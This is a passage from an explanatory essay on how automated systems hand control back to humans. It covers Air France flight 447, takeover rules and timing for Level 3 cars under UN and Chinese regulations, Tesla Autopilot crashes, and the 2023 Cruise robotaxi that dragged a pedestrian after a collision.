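A computer could also, in principle, have followed the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed instead of using the wrong speeds or leaving everything to the crew. In this procedure, pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed even if nobody can measure it. A computer could still measure the nose angle because inertial sensors don't rely on the Pitot probes.

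BEA did not test such a mode, but it did simulate about the first 50 seconds without any input from the pilot flying. The aircraft would have gradually rolled left, with little change in altitude or pitch. Freezing the controls would not have been safe for long, because the fan speed was 84% and level flight needed 95%. In alternate law, the A330 can slow down and stall without any stick input if thrust is too low.

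A mode that levelled the wings, held the nose angle and raised the thrust would probably have kept working until the icing on flight 447 cleared, since no speed display was wrong for more than about a minute. In the longest of the 13 earlier events, it would have had to work for three minutes and 20 seconds.

### Startle, surprise and lost practice

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024) gives a lightning strike with a loud bang as an example of a startling event. Surprise lasts longer and comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. People who cannot resolve the mismatch may feel they are losing control and then lose situation awareness, a correct picture of what is happening.

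BEA attributes the first excessive pull on the stick partly to startle. It finds the continued pulling harder to explain. The pilot may have been concentrating on the roll, or returning half-consciously to his earlier wish to climb above the cloud. He may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. The airflow was loud, the aircraft was shaking and, for a time, an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. At one point he reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes, which makes sense only if the aircraft is too fast.

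*The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, describes an accident with a similar failure to adjust. The automatic throttle had reduced thrust to idle. The captain took over but left thrust at idle for nine seconds, and the aircraft could not recover from the stall. The paper suggests that startle may have contributed, though an accident record alone cannot prove this.

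Simulators allow a fairer comparison. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator that models how an aircraft behaves beyond the stall. The pilots practised recovering from eight upsets in a fixed order, then from four stalls. Each pilot then faced both an expected stall and a surprise one, so differences in skill between pilots could not explain any difference between the two conditions. PsyPost reported the study as evidence that relying on predictable training scenarios is dangerous.

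Another Delft experiment, described by Montague, trained two groups of pilots in the same responses. One group practised them in varied and unexpected situations, and the other in a known, orderly sequence. The varied training was more effective. It also gave pilots practice in reframing, which means replacing a mistaken picture of the situation with a better one.

These experiments probably understate the problem, because pilots in a simulator know that something will go wrong. They also provide little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. Landman (2023) tested 40 airline pilots with an unexpected stall immediately after their training session and in the same simulator, but a pilot on a real flight might need the skill years later.

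Long-haul flying gives pilots little chance to maintain their hand-flying skills. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings, one for every 23 hours. The autopilot normally flies the cruise, so even an experienced pilot gets hardly any practice flying by hand at high altitude. Neither copilot had trained for this. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 ft, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

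### The dispute over cause

Airbus and Air France have blamed the pilots, and the BEA simulation supports a central part of their case by showing that the pilot's inputs, not the turbulence, caused most of the pitching and climbing. Their case is also supported by the 13 earlier events, in which the crews kept control after losing their airspeed readings. Those crews mostly held a normal cruise attitude or descended, but BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Many crews in such events doubted the stall warning, and thirteen successes are too few to show that crews rarely lose control.

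Several features of the cockpit made the crew's task harder. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick, and no instrument showed the angle of attack. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and returned several times. Before the failure it had been set to hold altitude, but it came back in a mode that directed the pilot to climb. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow it, although nobody can know where he was looking.

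The companies' earliest chance to prevent the accident was in the design of the sensors. Previous icing events had led Airbus and Air France to start replacing this model of probe, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. EASA had reviewed the events and decided not to require the change. The old probes exceeded the certification standard, but that standard did not account for the ice crystals found at high altitude. Faster replacement might not have been enough, since within months of the accident EASA allowed at most one of the newer Thales probes on each aircraft.

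The courts disagreed about how these failures relate to the pilots' actions. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted.

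dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued Airbus had underestimated the failure and told airlines too little about handling it, and that Air France had trained its crews inadequately. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal. Any further appeal would concern points of law rather than events in the cockpit, according to To Vima's *Ένοχες για ανθρωποκτονία Airbus και Air France 17 χρόνια μετά* (2026).

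The main question is whether a design may rely on a surprised crew to respond correctly. Regulators had classified the loss of airspeed as "major", a rating that assumed pilots would control the aircraft, recognise the fault and follow the procedure. After the accident, EASA test pilots repeated the failure in a simulator and confirmed the rating. But test pilots who know which failure they are evaluating cannot show how an unprepared crew will react. BEA concluded that the assumptions behind the rating had not held in the accident. BEA's evidence supports the appeal court's view that the pilots' errors had causes outside the cockpit, but it fits less well with "solely", because BEA also lists the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash.

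### Better probes, more practice and a substitute speed

Air France replaced the remaining old probes within eleven days of the accident, and by February 2010 it had fitted all its A330s and A340s with probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich. EASA began requiring that probes on new aircraft types work in ice crystals. These measures make the fault rarer but do not help a crew that still encounters it.

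From summer 2009, Air France pilots practised flying without reliable airspeed readings at high altitude and in alternate law. The airline also changed its rules so that the captain names the relief pilot, who sits on the left and monitors while the other copilot flies. On flight 447, the captain had only implied that the less experienced copilot was in charge.

NLR and the airline KLM conducted a study for EASA in which they developed a short technique for pilots to use after a startle or surprise, and gave 40 KLM pilots a training session on it. Using such a technique takes time, and a crew in cruise has that time if it leaves the aircraft in stable flight, but a crew close to V1 does not.

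BEA also recommended changes to the automation. It asked EASA to study adding a dedicated warning for when computers detect a fault of this kind, to review whether the flight director should return without crew action, and to re-examine the rule that silences the stall warning at very low measured speeds. It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator.

Some newer airliners, including the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, can calculate a substitute speed without the Pitot probes. The method relies on the fact that, in steady flight, lift equals weight. If *W* is the weight, *ρ* the air density, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack, then

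*v* = √(2*W* / *ρSC*).

The computer calculates the aircraft's weight from the load and the fuel burned, and small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack. An error of 10% in the lift coefficient changes the speed calculated from these by only about 5%. That is accurate enough to show a crew that the aircraft is slowing towards a stall, and an automatic mode could use the calculated speed as a check while it holds the nose angle and thrust.

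The substitute speed has to be independent of the fault it is meant to cover. On flight 447 the angle-of-attack vanes still worked when the Pitot probes iced up, so a substitute speed could have been calculated at first. But the A330's computers discarded the vane readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. A substitute speed that followed the same rule would have disappeared during the stall, as the stall warning did.

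## Cars that ask the driver to take over

Conditionally automated cars warn the driver before handing over control, keep driving while the driver gets ready, and stop by themselves if nobody responds. On Air France flight 447, by contrast, the autopilot disconnected and the crew tried to understand the problem afterwards.

SAE, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving while the system is on. The driver may look away from the road but must respond to a transition demand, the car's request to take over. At Level 2 the driver must supervise throughout, and at Level 4 the car does not depend on a driver as its fallback. The software that recognises lanes and other vehicles normally includes neural networks, so a Level 3 handover usually passes control from a learned controller to a person. Engineers cannot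 verify that person before the car leaves the factory, as they can a braking routine.

### When the car must issue a demand

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for this handover in cars with automated lane keeping systems. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h, but a car that uses the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a stop. Drivers may use the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

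A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the exit if the driver never responds. Like V1, this deadline is calculated backwards from the point where the space runs out.

An unplanned event is one that the car cannot foresee on a particular trip but that is likely to happen sooner or later. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event, and immediately after any failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

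### Ten seconds, then a stop

The demand to take over begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. At the same time, the car's own screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.

Within four seconds of the start of the demand, the warnings must become more intense and include one that the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. A manufacturer may give the driver longer. During the stop, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s².

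The table shows how far the car travels if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4.0 m/s². Each figure is rounded separately.

| Speed | Travelled in 10 s | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

At 130 km/h, the car must therefore issue the demand at least half a kilometre before a planned exit. If the car slowed gently at 1 m/s² during the ten seconds, it would need only about 396 m, because it would start the final stop at 94 km/h.

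Because of these distances, a Level 3 car needs enough other sensors to keep driving after one fails, which makes it fail-operational or at least fail-degraded. The regulation treats the loss of one sensor as an ordinary failure unless something else also threatens safe operation. After losing a camera at 130 km/h, the car may have to drive for 19 seconds and more than 500 m without it. The car in the opening example could not meet this requirement, because it had a single forward camera and less than three seconds to hand over, even at much lower speeds.

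The driver is also too slow to be the fallback for an obstacle. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead will reach it in 5.5 seconds, long before the ten seconds are over. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop from any operating speed before it reaches a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. The driver takes over when the car cannot continue the journey, but the car remains responsible for emergencies until the driver has done so.

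### Severe failures and imminent collisions

After a severe failure, the car may begin its stop immediately, without the ten-second wait, and may brake harder than 4.0 m/s². The failure can be in the automated system, such as the loss of an essential control computer, or in the vehicle, such as a power failure, defective brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Manufacturers must declare which failures trigger an immediate stop.

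The regulation allows for severe failures that may leave the car unable to meet the regulation's requirements. In that case, the car need only aim to enable a safe transition back to the driver. A driver who is reading when a tyre bursts may therefore have to take over a damaged car with little notice. This is a serious gap, although a rule could hardly guarantee that a car that has lost its power supply will drive well for ten seconds.

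The regulation sets a separate threshold for an imminent collision risk, which exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the crash. For a stationary obstacle, the threshold is 28 m at 60 km/h and 130 m at 130 km/h. If the obstacle is closer, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary and possibly swerving.

The automated system does not hand over to the driver while the danger lasts. If the driver tries to switch it off, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or block a steering input that would cause a collision. Auto GCAS can similarly cancel the pilot's inputs during a recovery. Once the danger is over, the automated system continues driving.

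### Checking that the driver is available

A transition demand is of little use if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also monitor for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable. It then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

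If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, these intervals can add up to 55 seconds in the worst case the regulation permits: 30 seconds before the car has to assume the driver is unavailable, 15 seconds of warnings and ten seconds of the transition demand. A car at 130 km/h would travel almost 2 km in this time and another 163 m while stopping. This is acceptable while the automated system works properly. If a severe failure happened during this time, however, the car would have no driver able to take over, so the manufacturer has to show that such a coincidence is rare enough.

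The regulation also specifies how the driver can take control. The driver can respond to a demand by holding the steering wheel, provided the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting a gaze towards the road or the mirrors. The driver can also deliberately override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. A third option is to press the off switch while in control of the steering.

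When the system switches off, the car must not change automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, because the driver might then believe the car was still doing part of the driving. Emergency braking stays on, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually.

### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the car's demand to the driver's first deliberate action. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested 32 people in a driving simulator. They issued the demand either five or seven seconds before the car reached the limit of what its automation could handle, and compared the results with manual driving. With the shorter warning, drivers decided sooner but generally made worse decisions, so a fast response does not show that a driver had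 enough time.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) set no deadline for taking over. Their 26 participants travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator and took control when they felt ready. When they had nothing else to do, the median time was about 4.6 seconds and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they had been reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the range was about 3 to 21 seconds.

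They also reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which drivers on average were warned 6.4 seconds ahead and took about three seconds to respond. Drivers who can choose their own pace thus take considerably longer than those facing a crash. However, the slowest participants might have responded sooner to the increasingly intense warnings that Regulation 157 requires, so the 26-second result does not show that such a driver would miss a real deadline.

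The most comprehensive comparison is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Mean takeover times in the studies ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds and averaged 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when the takeover request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Using a handheld device or doing another visual task slowed them down.

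The 2.7-second figure is an average across different tasks, warnings and deadlines, and most researchers chose deadlines short enough to force a quick response, so designers should not treat it as a property of human drivers. The effect of practice also matters on a real road, where a driver may go months without being asked to take over and then have to respond correctly to the first request.

### From touching the wheel to controlling the car

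A driver can put both hands on the wheel in a second or two, but to drive safely, the driver must also locate the other vehicles, judge the car's speed and relearn how strongly it responds to steering.

Drivers take much longer to steady their steering than to take over from the automation. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator either every six minutes or when drivers had been looking away from the road. In both conditions, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. After about ten seconds, their steering was steadier if the automation had switched off at the regular interval than if it had switched off because they were looking away.

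Small errors can be dangerous during this period. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is centered in a 3.5 m lane, with 0.85 m of space on each side. If the driver takes over at 130 km/h and lets the car point 1° away from the lane's direction, it drifts sideways at 0.63 m/s and reaches the line in 1.4 seconds.

Regulation 157 requires a test of the driver's grip and attention at the moment of transfer, but it sets no time for stable steering afterwards. A manufacturer could allow for this by issuing planned demands on a straight section with little traffic. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 1.4 km in 40 seconds, so the demand would have to come well before the half-kilometre that the stopping calculation requires.

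### Why an average is the wrong threshold

If engineers set the interval at the mean takeover time, a large share of drivers would respond too late. Takeover times have a long tail because nobody can respond instantly and a few people take much longer than the rest.

Suppose the median is five seconds and the times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, the mean is about 5.7 seconds.

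| Interval | Drivers who respond later | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 s (mean) | 40% | 206 m |
| 8 s | 17% | 289 m |
| 10 s | 8% | 361 m |
| 15 s | 1.4% | 542 m |
| 20 s | 0.3% | 722 m |

In this example, about one driver in twelve would fail to take over within ten seconds. Doubling the interval to twenty seconds would reduce this to about one in 360, but the car would have to keep driving reliably for another 361 m after the fault. The benefit of waiting longer depends on how reliably the damaged car can still drive.

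The spread of takeover times matters more than the mean. If the median stays at five seconds but the standard deviation of the logarithms rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the mean increases only from 5.7 to 6.4 seconds, but the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds doubles from 8% to 16%.

If the driver responds late, the car begins to stop, and the driver can still take over during the stop, so a late response does not necessarily lead to a crash. The drawback is an unnecessary stop, possibly in a traffic lane. If drivers failed to respond in time to 8% of 100,000 takeover demands, there would be about 8,000 automatic stops.

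Small experiments provide little evidence about the slowest drivers, because a random sample of 26 people has a 77% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1%. Volunteers may also be more alert than ordinary drivers because, like airline pilots in a simulator, they expect a problem.

Researchers can use simulators to repeat situations too dangerous to create on a public road and to compare warnings under identical conditions. But participants face no risk of injury, and a session of an hour or two cannot reproduce months of uneventful commuting. The results are therefore better for comparing how quickly drivers respond to different warnings than for estimating how many drivers will fail to respond on the road.

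### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Regulation 157 applies only to lane keeping on motorway-type roads. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two broader instruments for automated driving, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. There are two because countries certify vehicles differently. Under Regulation 185, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, while the technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

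According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough). This lets a manufacturer adapt its takeover strategy to the vehicle and the road, but the quality of the strategy then depends more on how critically the authorities examine the safety case.

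According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the May amendments also replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex, with a deceleration value of 4 m/s². The new term is a weaker claim, which fits Stolte and colleagues' point that a stopped car is not always safe.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an SAE comment that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. Manufacturers therefore need not report that a car reached a mitigated risk condition in such a place, at least under the item on failures to reach that condition. Regulators could miss a pattern of cars stopping in unsafe places unless other reports revealed it.

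For handover to a driver, the rules refer to the driver looking towards the area relevant to the driving task. A proposed explanation divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The driver might have to look at one zone or several, depending on the situation. This could be stricter than requiring a single glance at the road, but a driver can look at a mirror without noticing a lorry in it.

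The European Commission also proposed guidance on choosing test participants, who should resemble the system's expected users and not all be engineers. The draft encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants statistically. Such guidance discourages the kind of check that EASA ran with test pilots after the Air France accident. Another proposal, on tests of the fallback response, removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number. Without this information, an authority could not easily judge whether a successful test result applies to the slowest drivers.

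### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry says the standard covers the core requirements of the new UN technical regulation and adds national ones, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler describes it as not authoritative.

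Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, described its takeover rules in an interview, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026). A Level 3 car must check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. It must use at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, to judge whether the driver can take over, and each assessment may last no more than 30 seconds. These requirements closely resemble those in Regulation 157.

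A Level 3 car in China should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, while Regulation 157 requires a car to stop in the place with the lowest achievable risk, which may be its own lane.

| | UN Regulation 157 | UN rules of June 2026 | China's GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lane keeping on motorway-type roads, up to 130 km/h | Automated driving in general | Level 3 and 4, except automated parking |
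| Check on the driver | Two signs of availability within 30 s | Includes gaze towards areas relevant to driving | At least two indicators, each assessment at most 30 s |
| Aim of the automatic stop | Lowest achievable risk, possibly in the same lane | Mitigated risk condition | For Level 3, roadside without obstructing traffic |

Published accounts of the Chinese takeover interval disagree. *根据自动驾驶新国标，当系统出现故障时，必须执行的“最小风险策略”包含哪些步骤？* (汽车显微镜, 2026) describes a draft of the national standard. It states in one place that the car stops if the driver has not regained the ability to take over within 15 seconds of the request, and in another that the driver has at least 10 seconds.

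The article may have combined two separate intervals. Regulation 157 also contains both numbers, with 15 seconds of warnings for a driver who seems unavailable and at least ten seconds between a transition demand and the stop. If the Chinese standard has the same structure, both figures could be correct but measured from different moments. Sun's account does not give an interval. The article is not enough to establish either number as the legal limit; that requires the final text, which TechNode reports is now public.

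The law also has to divide liability between a system that was driving and a person who has just taken over, which 聯合新聞網's *自駕安全 陸公布強制國家標準…明年7月上路* (2026) describes as difficult. Under a draft revision of China's traffic law, manufacturers or importers would answer for traffic violations committed while the automated system was active, and they would have to prove any claim that the system was not involved. Many cases would then depend on an accurate record of when the driver took over, but that record would not show whether the driver had regained stable control yet.

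### Level 3 cars on the road

Few drivers have used such a system. In Europe, Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in the S-Class and EQS, at up to 95 km/h in Germany, and BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series at up to 60 km/h. Both speeds are below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows. In January 2026 Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class.

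*自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026) reports that two Level 3 models received conditional approval in China in 2025. They were a Changan for congested traffic at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for speeds up to 80 km/h. The approvals covered pilot operation by designated companies, not general sale. By August 2026, the first Level 3 cars had begun to drive in specified areas.

Supervised assistance (Level 2) is far more common. The Chinese ministry's figures quoted in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* show it in 70.5% of passenger vehicles.

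### Supervised assistance and the last second before impact

A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, so it looks much like a Level 3 car from the driver's seat. But United Nations rules treat Level 2 systems as capable of only part of the driving task. The driver must watch the road continuously and correct the car whenever necessary, with or without a warning. Designers therefore assume that drivers need no time to regain attention, although experience suggests that they do.

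In June 2022 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Most of the cars issued a collision warning, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes.

A distracted driver can do almost nothing in one second. In that time, a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m, and braking instantly at 8 m/s² would slow it by only 29 km/h. But the drivers could have acted earlier. Where video existed, the emergency scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

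NHTSA's finding does not prove that the crashes happened because Autopilot stopped controlling the car. Most of them were probably unavoidable by then, and a driver's late braking may itself have switched the system off. The finding also does not prove that Tesla designed Autopilot to disengage so that the company could blame the driver. Disengaging in the last second would not keep a crash out of the data, because NHTSA's crash-reporting rules cover any crash in which such a system was in use during the preceding 30 seconds. The 16 cases cannot show how often Autopilot fails or whether it is more dangerous than manual driving, because NHTSA selected them for being crashes of a particular kind.

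They do show that the drivers were not acting as the fallback the design required. A larger NHTSA review, which ended in April 2024, supports this. Of 467 crashes the agency analysed in detail, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

Regulation 157 prohibits a Level 3 car from handing over in the same way. In the last second before an impact, the car must keep braking or steering to avoid the crash, whether or not the driver has noticed anything.

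Two more recent crashes involved cars that had already stopped. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, relays the news site Electrek's reports on two 2020 Model 3s. One stopped in the centre lane of the I-4 motorway in Florida on the evening of 6 October 2025, where a lorry struck it and pushed it into another. The other stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 am on 31 October, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both drivers died.

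Tesla confirmed in its reports to the US regulator that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars and that they were stationary. But it redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field on the system's operating area as confidential business information. The public therefore cannot tell whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars, or whether something else failed. It is also unclear whether either car had warned its driver. Popa adds that the Dutch regulator, which approved Tesla's newer supervised system in April 2026, kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. An EU-wide vote on that system is expected in October.

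A stationary car on a motorway is hard for others to avoid, whatever made it stop. A lorry travelling at 100 km/h needs about 138 m to stop if its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². At night, the driver may not realise from that distance that the car ahead is stationary. A Level 3 car that stops in its own lane after an unanswered takeover demand creates the same danger. Regulation 157 reduces it by requiring hazard lights from the start of the stop and, for systems that operate above 60 km/h, the ability to change lanes towards the shoulder. Neither measure helps much if the shoulder is full or the traffic behind is too dense for the car to cross.

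## The Cruise robotaxi that moved again after hitting a pedestrian

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so after a collision its software must choose a fallback itself or ask remote staff for help. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 ft (6 m) underneath it.

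Most of the public evidence comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote about the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes, relying on data from Cruise. The public version omits much of Exponent's analysis. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two timelines and advises readers to assume that both documents show the company in the best possible light. He had no other data, so he can challenge their interpretation but not their measurements.

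### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the kerb lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The times in the table count from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

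| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | Robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | Robotaxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
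| 1.78 s | First stop | 0 |
| 1.83 s | Pullover begins | Up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a second stop | Not stated |
| 8.8 s | Final stop | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a neural network predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman argues that this conflicted with California's rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Speeding up also reduced the margin for braking. If the car had stayed at 22 km/h, it would have needed only a little over half the braking distance it needed at 30 km/h.

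The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether one might hit the other.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would just have avoided the pedestrian if its software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, allowing for the delay in the brakes. She landed in the lane at that moment, 6.55 m from where the car hit her, so the software had to command braking immediately, but it took another half second. If it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, it would have had about 2.1 seconds to command braking. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Its conclusion that most human drivers would have braked too late is more convincing, because they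 typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

A faster trigger could cause more "phantom braking", in which an automated car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, relates the half-second delay to this problem.

### Two errors and a second movement

After a collision, Cruise's software used the kind of object, the side of the car that had been hit and other data to estimate the severity and choose a response. As a precaution, it counted every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. It therefore treated the unidentified object in front of the car as a person, even though it had last recognised the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact.

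The software then mistook the frontal impact for a side impact. It located the impact using the woman's tracked position from just before the collision. The lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, because most of her body was too low and too close to the car. The software therefore placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but after a side impact the rules called for a less severe response, a stop in the outermost lane.

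The car was already in the outermost lane, so it still had no need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still.

Exponent found no failed sensor, actuator or computer and no software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A monitor that checked only for broken components would therefore have had no fault to respond to. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation.

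The software had tracked the pedestrian for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. The two collisions then left her in an unusual position and too close for the lidar to detect properly, just when the choice of fallback depended on where she was. The first stop lasted only about 0.05 seconds, enough for a camera that takes 30 images per second to deliver one or two, so the software had almost no time to correct its estimate of where she was.

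The car also had evidence of the pedestrian that did not depend on the faulty track. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the wheel ran over her, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

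A check intended for mechanical problems ended the pullover. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made the left front wheel spin. The left rear wheel also turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but it took three seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² from the pullover's top speed of 12 km/h would have taken less than one second. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 ft (30 m).

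### Stay, pull over or wait for a person

After the first stop, the car could have stayed where it was, pulled over to the roadside, or waited for someone at Cruise's remote assistance centre to confirm that it could move. These options required very different amounts of information.

| Choice | Information required | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Remain stationary | Whether the car had hit someone, and how dangerous the traffic around it was | A detected collision with a presumed person, on a city street with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit |
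| Pull over | Where everyone was, including anyone under the car, and where the road edge lay | A wrong position for the pedestrian, a mislabelled lane edge and a camera image of her legs that the software did not recognise |
| Wait for remote confirmation | A person's judgement, based on a clear view of the scene | A request for help, and a video and audio link within five seconds of impact |

Staying stopped required the least information. Pulling over requires almost as much as ordinary driving, and the software is less likely to have that information after a collision. Cruise's fallback relied on the same tracking that had just failed, whereas the Collins taxiing system had a simple fallback and separate monitors.

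The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could not steer the car but gave guidance when its software sent a request. After the crash, the car sent a request for help but started to pull over before receiving a response. It may already have been moving for about three seconds when the staff were connected. According to Cruise's notes from later interviews, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could see and hear the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over.

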